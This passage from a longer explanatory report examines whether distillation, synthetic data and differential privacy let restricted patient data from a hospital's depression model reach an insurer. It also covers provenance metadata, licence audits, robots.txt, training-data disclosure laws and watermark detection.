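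Hard distillation carried more risk. The researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it generate the rest, and trained a new student on the results. This student also memorised 0.07 per cent of the passages, but it inherited 50 that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, about 2.7 times as many as the soft-distilled student. This is probably because when the teacher reproduces a memorised passage, its "synthetic" continuation is the original text, which the hard loss then trains the student to reproduce exactly. Fifty passages in a million is a small number, but even one matters if it contains something as sensitive as a patient's account of a suicide in the family.

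The student in the main experiment trained on the same dataset as its teacher. The comparison with the baseline therefore shows that a model memorises less of the same text when trained with the soft loss than with the ordinary loss. It does not show what would reach a student that had never trained on that text, as would be the case if the firm distilled the hospital's model using other people's speech.

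### Why other studies found more leakage

Machine translation gave the opposite result. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each of five language directions, then trained smaller students on the same source sentences paired with the teacher's translations. The students' training data included an original translation only where the teacher had reproduced it exactly, which happened for 18.4 per cent of the pairs on average. For comparison, they trained a baseline of the same size as the student on all the original pairs.

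The students nevertheless reproduced 3.4 per cent more of the original translations than the baselines did. Under a stricter test, a model had to produce the full translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. The share of reproduced translations that met this test was 57 per cent higher in students than in baselines. By the same test, the students also memorised some of the teacher's own wording. Given a shortened source sentence, one student added a website address that it could have learned only from the teacher's translation of the full sentence. Dankers and Raunak note that users rarely encounter such failures, so the 57 per cent is a large relative increase in an uncommon problem.

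*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), an older study, tested for a different kind of leak. It used membership inference to find out whether one could tell from a student model which records its teacher had trained on. The two models had separate training sets. With CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the teacher trained on 30,000 images and the student on 14,725 others, which the teacher had labelled with its probabilities.

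For each record, the attacker trains many imitation models, half with the record and half without, and notes how their outputs differ. The attacker then checks which group the real student resembles. On average, the attack was less accurate against students than against teachers, but for many records accuracy hardly fell. For the least protected 5 per cent of records, accuracy dropped by less than 8 percentage points on the photographs and less than 4 on Texas100, a dataset of hospital stays.

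The information reached the student through the teacher's answers about other records. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73 per cent accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot from predictions for ten other images alone. Only two of those images showed birds, and most of the rest had similar red tones. In the hospital's case, a patient with an unusual way of speaking might slightly change the model's scores for strangers who sound similar, and the firm's student would then learn from those scores.

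| | Borkar and colleagues | Dankers and Raunak | Jagielski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's inputs | Text from the teacher's training set | Source sentences from the teacher's training set | Separate records |
| What the student learned to match | Teacher's probabilities, or its continuations | Teacher's translations | Teacher's probabilities |
| Test | Exact continuation of a passage | Exact reproduction of a translation | Membership inference |
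| Compared with | Same-sized model trained on the original data | Same-sized model trained on the original data | Teacher |
| Result for the student | Less memorisation | More memorisation | Less leakage on average, little change for some records |

The membership results are compatible with the Pythia results, because a record can change a model's predictions enough for a statistical test to detect it even if the model can't recite any of it. The studies also measure different things. Borkar and colleagues count passages across a whole dataset, while Jagielski and colleagues focus on the worst-protected records. A higher temperature reduced recitation in the Pythia student but made membership inference slightly easier in the experiments on photographs.

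The conflict over memorisation is harder to resolve. Dankers and Raunak's use of hard distillation can't fully explain it, because the hard-distilled Pythia student also memorised less than its baseline. The task probably matters, since a source sentence largely determines its translation and is therefore a much stronger cue than the opening of a web page. A teacher's translations also tend to be more uniform than human ones, which may make them easier for a small model to learn exactly. The translation models learned from scratch on tens of millions of pairs, whereas the Pythia models had already had extensive general training. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

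Both studies suggest that a record only a large model could memorise is unlikely to pass through distillation word for word, whether the text is a web page or a translation. Dankers and Raunak looked at examples that the teacher handled well only because they were in its training set, which is close to the definition of training influence, and found that students were not especially likely to reproduce them.

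### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even if the firm removes every mention of illness from the hospital model's outputs, a model trained on them may still pick up some of the hospital model's traits. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to favour owls and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

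One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. If the student started from the same parameters as the teacher, training it to reproduce those choices also tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways. A reviewer reading the lists would find no mention of owls to remove.

In 2026, researchers disputed whether the effect was an artefact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it peaked at intermediate ranks, weakened at very low and very high ones, and vanished under full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on context. One student trained with a particular standing instruction named wolves in 98 per cent of answers when that instruction was present, and in only 1 per cent when a different instruction replaced it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and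 colleagues, 2026) likewise found the effect only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter.

Later experiments contradict the claim in its strong form. Feng and colleagues point out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, or step size, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

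Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect under full fine-tuning, with an optimiser that does not adapt its steps. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that it persists up to LoRA rank 256 and, for one trait, under full fine-tuning. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the data needed. The effect is fragile, and the same lists can transfer a strong preference in one training set-up and almost none in another. A firm that inspects a synthetic dataset before selling it can't tell from the text alone what a buyer's model will learn.

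Transfer is also much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. When both began as the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students that Tang and colleagues trained on number lists gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. Among those, the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial parameters and training data order, the share fell to 19 per cent and the median to 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between different model families. The firm's student will probably inherit more if it is built from the same general model the hospital used than if it is built from another company's.

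None of these experiments used personal data. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic. A preference for owls can affect everything the teacher writes, whereas one recording among thousands barely changes a model. Even simple traits often transfer imprecisely. In 75 per cent of the cases examined in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait did, as when a teacher that favoured emerald made its student favour green. These results are poor evidence that a student could learn a patient's name or words from a list of numbers. However, Zhao and Zhong cite separate work showing that distillation can pass on information about memorised examples the student never saw.

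The evidence on abilities is more worrying. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used seemingly unrelated text to transfer a better ability to count letters and a newly learned ability to predict the outputs of a small neural network, though success depended heavily on the set-up. They did not test anything like detecting depression. Still, the hospital cannot assume that filtering out medical content will keep the ability it built from patients' recordings out of the firm's model.

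Soft distillation leaves even less for filters to catch. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the training text, the researchers screened it for any mention of the animal, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The preference still passed to the student, partly because those probabilities covered animal names that never appeared in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply but did not stop.

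### Gaining the benefit without the text

A student model can gain most of the benefit of restricted data while retaining little of the text that would reveal that the data was used. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, the OLMo-2 student could reproduce about a hundredth as many passages as its teacher. Yet it closed 78 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the teacher in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, and the Qwen-3 student closed about the same share.

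The Pythia student closed only 19 per cent of the gap, so the benefit varies widely. These students were trained on the same data as the teacher, so their advantage over the baseline came from the teacher's guidance, not from extra records. The OLMo 2 model that Barbero and colleagues trained on extracted text is closer to the firm's case, because it matched most of the original results without being trained on the original dataset. But its training text included near-copies of that dataset, which an investigator might recognise.

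The firm's service may not need even near-copies of patients' sentences. Insurers would pay for the general relationship between speech and depression, which a student model can learn from the hospital model's scores for thousands of strangers. If a lawyer for the patients prompted the student with the opening words of the patients' interviews and it failed to continue them, the firm could present this as evidence that it had not used their data. But the student would be equally likely to fail if the firm had distilled the hospital's model.

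Membership inference might still pick out some unusual patients, but the attack that Jagielski and colleagues used requires many imitation models and data similar to the teacher's, which the hospital has but a patient acting alone does not. If the hospital runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show that one customer sent an implausible number of recordings, and a watermark in the outputs could add evidence. If it has handed over the parameters, the firm can query the model as often as it likes without leaving any log at the hospital. Developers can use the loss of memorised text to make deletion more thorough, by distilling a model after unlearning. But the same loss removes the evidence that patients whose recordings trained the hospital's model would be most likely to find.

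## Whether synthetic data escapes the restrictions on its source

The hospital could keep its model on its own servers and release only invented interviews. To make synthetic text, developers often fine-tune a general language model on private records, prompt it to write new records of the same kind, and publish only the new records. Anyone who downloads the interviews can read them and train models on them, but cannot prompt the hospital's model with the opening words of a patient's account.

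A model's output can depend on a record without containing a copy of it. For this reason, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, reject the argument, often made by companies that sell synthetic data, that the data is anonymous because no synthetic record corresponds to a real person. Suppose only one of the hospital's patients is a deep-sea diver, and several of the invented interviews are with depressed divers. None of them matches the real interview, but someone who knows that the diver attended the hospital could guess that the diver took part in the study and was diagnosed with depression. The guess might be wrong, since a general model can invent divers without having seen one in the hospital's data.

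Vendors commonly check that no synthetic record is too similar to a real one. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (2026) cites an attack on such tests by Ganev and De Cristofaro that reconstructed 78 to 100 per cent of the outliers in the training data. Researchers are often no more careful. Zhao and colleagues report that only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data at ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, backed their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or a simulated attack.

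### What synthetic text reveals

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested how much an attacker can learn from synthetic text alone. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on two public datasets, SST-2 (about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews) and AG News (120,000 news articles). They had prepared 1,000 extra records, known as canaries, and planted about half of them in the training data, repeating each 12 times. The fine-tuned model then generated a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

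The attacker has to work out which canaries were in the training data. In the most successful attack, they count how often each pair of words appears in sequence in the synthetic text, and use the counts to estimate the probability of a canary's wording. They then divide this estimate by the average of the same estimates for synthetic text from four comparison models, two of which were trained on the canary. A high ratio suggests that the canary was in the training data.

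The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a random canary from the training data gets a higher score than a random one that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Attacks through the synthetic text reached 0.71 on the film reviews and 0.66 on the news, and slightly more (0.74 and 0.68) when the canaries were ordinary reviews and articles. Attacks on the model itself reached between 0.91 and 0.999. A canary had to occur about eight times more often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model, and in some comparisons 16 times.

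The attacks did not depend on copied passages. In one experiment with 50-word canaries, the synthetic text contained an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs when the model had trained on that canary and 28.0 when it had not. Eight-word sequences from the canaries almost never appeared in either case. A hospital employee who searched the invented interviews for patients' sentences could therefore find none even if the interviews leaked information about the patients.

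The tests assumed a strong attacker, who knew the exact wording of each canary and had comparison models trained on the rest of the data. A patient who gave one interview would probably be harder to detect than a canary, while one who told the same story every week for three months would be closer to the test conditions. Very strange text was the safest, because the model memorised it but rarely used it when asked for an ordinary review. In the film review tests, the most exposed canaries began like a normal review and then became unusual, as an interview might if a patient answered routine questions and then described a rare event.

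Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, developed a stronger attack. They fine-tuned a model on the Enron emails, a public collection from a collapsed energy company, with 3,000 canaries added and repeated ten times each. They had the model write 100,000 synthetic emails, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy can accumulate traces that are too thinly spread for word counts to detect, and it gave much clearer evidence than word counts of which canaries had been in the training data. It could also complete some canaries from their first 50 tokens. Attacks on the model that wrote the emails were still far more successful, so keeping its model private would give the hospital real protection.

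Neither study shows how often the details of real people reappear. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) addressed this by randomly splitting each dataset in two and generating synthetic records from only one half. They then looked for personal details, such as phone numbers, that appeared in exactly one original record and in the synthetic data. A match with the unused half cannot be a leak from training on that half, so the number of these "phantom" matches shows how many to expect without such a leak.

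Ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of financial documents containing fictitious personal details produced 763 matches, 492 with the training half and 271 with the unused half. The difference of 221 is a rough estimate of the real leaks. Counting every match as a leak would have overstated the problem more than threefold, though a patient whose phone number appears by coincidence may still get unwanted calls.

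Amin and colleagues also tested a simpler method, instructing a language model to rewrite each record without personal information or copied sentences. On the Postings dataset, 116 of the 121 matches came from the training half. On comments by *New York Times* readers, an attack that compared the meaning of records instead of their wording reached an AUC of 0.93. Each rewritten record has a single real source, so the hospital should not treat rewritten interviews as equivalent to newly generated ones.

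### Differential privacy

Attacks can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out. The limit that differential privacy sets on each person's effect on the output holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. In the definition given by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

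Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the output can depend on any one person. The bound applies in both directions because *D* and *D*′ can swap places. The term δ allows a small probability that the stricter bound fails, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of people. Ponomareva and colleagues consider an ε below 1 strong protection and one below 10 reasonable.

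To train a model this way, developers usually change the training step described earlier:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/*B*) × [Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ_old, *x*ᵢ)) + noise]

Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so no single recording can move the parameters far. The random noise is large enough to hide whether the sum included any one gradient. Software adds up the privacy loss from every step to give ε for the whole training run.

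The guarantee also covers whatever anyone later makes from the output. Suppose the firm applies a procedure *f* to the hospital's synthetic interviews, such as training its own model on them. Take any set *T* of possible results, and let *S* contain every synthetic dataset that *f* would turn into a member of *T*. The firm's result is in *T* exactly when the hospital's output is in *S*, so

Pr[*f*(*M*(*D*)) ∈ *T*] = Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ = e^ε × Pr[*f*(*M*(*D*′)) ∈ *T*] + δ

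If *f* involves chance, as training does, the inequality holds for each set of random choices fixed in advance, and therefore for their average. The same reasoning applies when the insurer distils the firm's model, and at every later step, as long as nobody uses the patients' recordings again. Mathematicians call this property post-processing. Unlike a purpose label, which is lost as soon as someone fails to copy it, this guarantee doesn't depend on later holders' cooperation.

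If the hospital does return to the recordings, the privacy losses add up. Two synthetic datasets made from the same patients, each with ε = 1, have a combined guarantee of only ε = 2, so the hospital has to keep track of every release.

### What epsilon means for one patient

Suppose an insurer's analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain person was in the hospital's study, and then examines a release with ε = 1 and δ = 0. By Bayes' rule, the release can multiply the odds of inclusion by at most e^ε, or about 2.72:

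odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

The odds start at 1 to 1 and can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73 per cent. An analyst who started at 1 per cent could reach only about 2.7 per cent. For a starting point of 50 per cent, *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) gives the general limit as 1/(1 + e^−ε):

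| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

When δ is above zero, a release can by chance exceed these limits. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) derives limits for this case and, for noise drawn from a normal distribution, an upper bound on how often releases exceed them.

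The formal limit at ε = 10 guarantees almost nothing, but actual leakage can be low. When Amin and colleagues repeated their test on the financial documents with ε = 10, the number of matches fell from 763 to 26. Of these, 15 came from the training half and 11 from the unused half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On another dataset, an attack using canaries still did slightly better than guessing. The figures in the table describe the worst case, while these tests measure only how well particular attacks performed.

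The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the hospital applies ε = 1 to each recording and a patient made ten, the guarantee for that patient weakens to ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend grouping all of a person's records wherever possible. Even then, several relatives may each describe the same family member's illness, which weakens that person's protection. *SynBench* (2025) notes that the guarantee also does not cover private text that the general model saw before fine-tuning.

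### The cost in quality

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn anything new from differentially private text. It used two collections of about 200,000 records each, one of invented descriptions of fictional creatures and one of news articles published after the model's training data ended. For each collection, a generator trained on the records and wrote synthetic text. A fresh copy of the same general model then trained on that text and answered questions. About 200 records supported each answer about the creatures, and at least 200 supported each answer about the news, so no answer was an individual's secret. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with 4 billion parameters.

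| Training text | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Original records | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, without differential privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Ordinary synthetic text preserved nearly everything, while differentially private text lost most of it even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is very weak. Training on the ε = 10 text made the model worse at the news questions. Yet the text still resembled the original creature descriptions, with a similarity score that fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 (the maximum is 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping causes part of the loss, because names and numbers tend to produce large gradients. Training a model directly on the original records with differential privacy gave similarly poor results, so most of the loss occurs before the generator writes any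 text.

The loss in performance is smaller in some other tests. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) measured how well models classify text, using the macro-F1 score, which gives every category equal weight. A model trained on the original records scored 34.6 per cent, one trained on the paper's differentially private text scored 24.9, and one trained on text from the more usual method, private fine-tuning, scored 20.1.

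Detecting depression is also a classification task, and the relevant signs recur across thousands of recordings, so the noise may obscure them less than it obscures facts about a particular creature. Neither study used speech or clinical data, however. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) note in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that privacy techniques tend to reduce accuracy most for groups with few members in the data. The hospital's synthetic interviews might therefore work acceptably for most patients but poorly for those who speak a minority dialect.

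### The pattern that reaches the insurer

A guarantee for each patient doesn't prevent the insurer's use. Suppose the hospital measures the fraction of each interview that the patient spends in silence. The average is 0.60 for 1,000 patients with depression and 0.40 for 1,000 without. Removing one patient can change a group's average by at most 0.001, so the hospital can publish both averages with ε = 1 by adding noise of roughly that size. The difference between the groups is 0.20, about 200 times the noise. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether a given patient took part, but an insurer can learn that long silences are a sign of depression.

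This is how differential privacy is supposed to work. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) defines a privacy-preserving analysis partly as one that reveals useful information about the population. The inequality that defines differential privacy has no term for who uses the output or why, so a clinic and an insurer can learn the same thing from that output. Current methods might distort a more complex voice pattern enough to make the insurer's product unreliable, but they would distort it for clinical researchers too, and better methods would preserve it for both.

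One can object that the hospital has wronged nobody, because a fact about people with depression does not belong to any one of them. Leaving out one patient's data, whether through refusal or later retraining, would barely change the pattern, and if every patient could veto the pattern's use, most medical statistics would be impossible. Many specialists make a similar distinction. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 experts agreed that a dataset can disclose a personal attribute only about someone whose data it contains. In their view, objecting to accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework than privacy metrics provide.

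Cofone and colleagues answer that people also have interests as members of groups. If a company makes synthetic data from its users' records of sexual orientation, the data can help it identify gay people who never used its service, exposing them to harassment or discrimination. Synthetic training data also doesn't protect the people the finished model is used on. An insurance applicant screened for depression by voice has to submit a real recording, even if the model was trained on synthetic interviews. If those interviews reflect stereotypes about how depressed people speak, the applicant's score may be wrong as well as intrusive.

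Patients would not each get a veto under this approach either. Cofone and colleagues argue that individual choice cannot prevent group harms, and that the law should set standards based on the risks data creates, whether or not it identifies anyone. They acknowledge the legal scholars Gal and Lynskey's concern that privacy law could then extend too far and make much publicly available data less useful.

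The objection succeeds against a single patient who claims to own the pattern. But the hospital's promise to allow only clinical use did not depend on ownership, and the hospital can break it without revealing anything about any patient. Differential privacy also weakens a patient's reason to refuse, because with a small ε the insurer's model would be almost the same whether or not they took part. To protect them from the higher premium either way, the hospital would have to restrict what buyers may do with the synthetic interviews, for example through a licence, and the buyers would have to pass that restriction on.

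## Tracing a model back to its data with provenance records and statistical tests

A buyer can respect the hospital's licence only if it comes with the data, and to enforce the licence, the hospital must show that a later model was derived from its interviews. A provenance record is a structured statement of where data came from, who handled it and on what terms. If every holder passed it on, it would both inform buyers of the terms and help the hospital trace later models. If someone drops the record, the hospital has to look for evidence in the later model's behaviour, and the most reliable tests work only if the hospital marked its text before releasing it.

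### Fields for consent and permitted use

The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of companies, has developed Data Provenance Standards for describing datasets. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data over time), legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. For the invented interviews, the hospital could enter its licence under legal rights, "clinical research" under intended use, and "no use in insurance" under restrictions.

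IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial of the standards. Staff with varying experience filled in records for several kinds of dataset, and the company's AI ethics specialists checked the results. IBM says it cleared datasets faster, but it gives no figures and acknowledges that other changes at the time also helped. It asked the Alliance to make intended use a mandatory field, so that reviewers could more easily judge whether a dataset suited a purpose and complied with its licence. It also advised asking which privacy tool the supplier had used instead of whether the data is anonymised, because answering the latter correctly requires knowledge of several legal definitions. A hospital employee could name the tool used for the synthetic interviews without settling whether the interviews are anonymous.

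The standards organisation OASIS is turning the Alliance's work into a formal technical standard, a plan it announced in March 2025 (OASIS, 2025). It published a first committee draft on 7 May 2026 and accepted comments until 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). The committee wants organisations to tag data "down to database, table, and column levels" (OASIS, *Call for Participation*). A restriction tagged to a diagnosis column applies to every patient in it, so column tags can't restrict the use of just one patient's diagnosis.

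MLCommons, an engineering consortium, develops Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning datasets. Version 1.1, released in February 2026, gives publishers two ways to express permitted use (MLCommons, 2026). They can add tags such as "General Research Use" or "Non-Commercial Use" from the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a vocabulary that biomedical researchers developed for consent conditions. For finer conditions, they can include a policy in ODRL, the language used earlier for the hospital's consent clause. The *Croissant Format Specification* also adopts a W3C vocabulary for recording a dataset's history.

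The Open Data Institute reports that more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, have Croissant metadata. The institute suggests that AI agents could use DUO and ODRL terms to check whether they may use a dataset. However, its count includes datasets with any Croissant metadata, which can describe columns and file types without including a consent tag.

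The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed content credentials for recordings, images and video. A credential is a signed statement attached to a media file, listing who made the file, with what tools, and how they edited it. An optional part, which a separate group of creators and companies now maintains, lets the creator allow, forbid or set conditions on data mining and AI training. The signature reveals whether someone has altered the file or the statement, but it can't stop anyone from removing the statement. A program that converts a recording to another audio format may discard the credential without the operator noticing.

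| Format | What it describes | Where permitted use appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards | A dataset, table or column | Legal rights, intended use, restrictions |
| Croissant 1.1 | A dataset and its fields | DUO tags or an ODRL policy |
| Content credentials | One media file | Optional statement on mining and training |
| ISO consent record | One person's consent | Purposes, and events such as withdrawal |

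Only the consent record can show that an individual patient has changed their mind. To record a withdrawal in the other formats, the hospital would need a registry like EnCoRe's and would have to send new metadata to everyone who holds a copy.

### Missing and inaccurate licences

Most evidence on how well terms of use stay with data as it is passed on comes from copyright licences. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. They traced each dataset to its original creators and compared the creators' terms with the licence shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they showed were wrong. The errors often made a dataset look less restricted than its creators intended.

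Terms also disappear at later steps. In 2025 Jewitt and colleagues followed licences through 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a more permissive licence. Much of this could be carelessness, because developers usually pick a standard open-source licence from a menu when they start a project, and nothing in that process requires them to check the model's terms.

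A dataset can have a correct licence and still contain health records whose subjects never agreed to the uses the licence allows. The audits are therefore only indirect evidence about consent, but their results are discouraging. Copyright licences have standard names, a field on the hosting site and owners who may sue. Consent conditions often have none of these, so they probably get lost at least as often as licences do.

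The position paper *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) argues that voluntary effort won't be enough. It asks developers to publish structured documentation of their data, and asks regulators to set minimum standards for large developers and to fund shared libraries of datasets. Mandatory documentation fields would reduce omissions more than errors, since someone who doesn't understand a required field can guess.

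### Refusals at the point of collection

The hospital's researchers started from a general model that another company had trained partly on web text. That text may include posts from a forum where some of the same patients wrote about their illness. Nobody asked the patients for consent, so the only restriction on those posts may be one that the forum's operator set.

Website operators usually express refusal in robots.txt, a text file listing which automated programs may fetch which pages. The file is a request, and under its technical standard the rules are not a form of access authorisation. It also has no field for purposes. An operator who wants a forum to appear in search results but not in training data can request this only if each company uses separately named programs for search and training. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical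 standards, formed a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to address this. Its drafts define categories of use, such as training AI models, and a way to state a preference about each in robots.txt or in the response that a web server sends with a page.

Website owners quickly began refusing crawlers more often once they learned about AI training. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training sets, including C4, a collection of web text gathered in 2019. Within about a year, robots.txt files had fully blocked crawlers from more than 5 per cent of C4's text and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Many sites set stricter limits in their terms of service, which restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. These terms often conflicted with robots.txt, so a crawler that obeyed robots.txt could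 still breach them. A refusal issued in 2024 also has no technical effect on the copies of C4 that developers already have.

The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) would give such refusals some legal weight. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The guidelines apply to private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone else to do it, or obtain a dataset that another organisation has already scraped, so they also cover a company that buys the forum posts from a data broker.

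The draft's main requirements follow from the GDPR's general principles. A collector must comply with purpose limitation and must inform the people concerned, though not individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. To collect no more than it needs, it could define precise criteria in advance, filter out certain categories of data, and consider using synthetic data instead. It could also exclude sites that structurally contain certain types of data and sites that "clearly oppose" scraping. After collection, it could filter again and anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. The EDPB also recommends timestamping the data to help keep it accurate. Timestamps could later help establish whether a refusal was already in place when the collector fetched a page.

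The draft lists excluding sites that refuse crawling in robots.txt as one of several possible measures, so a refusal would not be a ban, but ignoring it would count against a company. Private companies often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, and must then weigh those interests against the rights of the people concerned. Excluding some sources by default is one safeguard that can count in their favour.

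Posts about depression are health data, which companies may not process without a specific exception under Article 9. The EDPB considers that the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *GC and Others* can be relevant when a company collects such data only incidentally. The Court held that a search engine must observe the ban within the limits of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The company would still need measures to prevent the collection and spread of sensitive data, and the EDPB wants a case-by-case analysis. On this reasoning, a developer that collects a few posts about depression in a very large crawl has a better defence than one that targets a depression forum.

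Even when AI companies fully obey a robots.txt file, they are following the website operator's decision. The patients can't add such a file to their own posts, so the forum's operator can allow AI companies to collect posts when members object, or block them when a member would gladly contribute.

### Training-data disclosure laws

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. A provider names the large public datasets it used and states whether it also used licensed data, data from its own users or synthetic data. It also lists the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. That list would include a large discussion site but probably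 not a small forum for people with depression.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it.

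Both laws require developers to describe training data only by dataset or domain. A developer can meet California's requirement on personal information by stating that a dataset contains some, and neither law requires it to report what the people in the data agreed to. The firm's screening service might fall outside both laws, because a model that only scores recordings for depression is hardly general-purpose and, if it returns only a number, may not count as generative. Patients who suspect that the service was derived from the hospital's model would therefore need another way to find out.

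### How a watermark test works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model writes. In a common version, a secret key and the last few tokens together determine one half of the vocabulary, and the software nudges the model towards that half for the next token. Readers don't notice because the favoured half changes at every position and the model usually has several suitable words to choose from. Someone with the key can reconstruct the favoured half at each position and count how often the text's tokens fall into it.

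Text written without the key should contain about 50 favoured tokens in every 100. If *N* is the number of tokens scored and *K* the number of favoured ones, the p-value is the probability of getting at least *K* by chance:

p = Σ (from *k* = *K* to *N*) C(*N*, *k*) × 0.5^*N*

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tokens out of *N*. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) use an example with 65 favoured tokens out of 100, for which the formula gives about 0.0018.

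A model trained on watermarked text can pick up some of the watermark's preference for certain tokens, a property researchers call radioactivity. This preference is usually much weaker in the model's output than in the original text, so a tester needs more tokens to detect it.

| Tokens scored | Favoured tokens | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 65% | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 52 | 52% | 0.38 |
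| 10,000 | 5,200 | 52% | 0.00003 |

A share of 52 per cent is strong evidence in a collection of 10,000 tokens but negligible evidence in a single paragraph. The p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would produce a result at least this extreme, not the probability that the firm is innocent. If the hospital tested 1,000 unrelated models and accused every one with a p-value of 0.0018 or less, it would expect to make about two false accusations.

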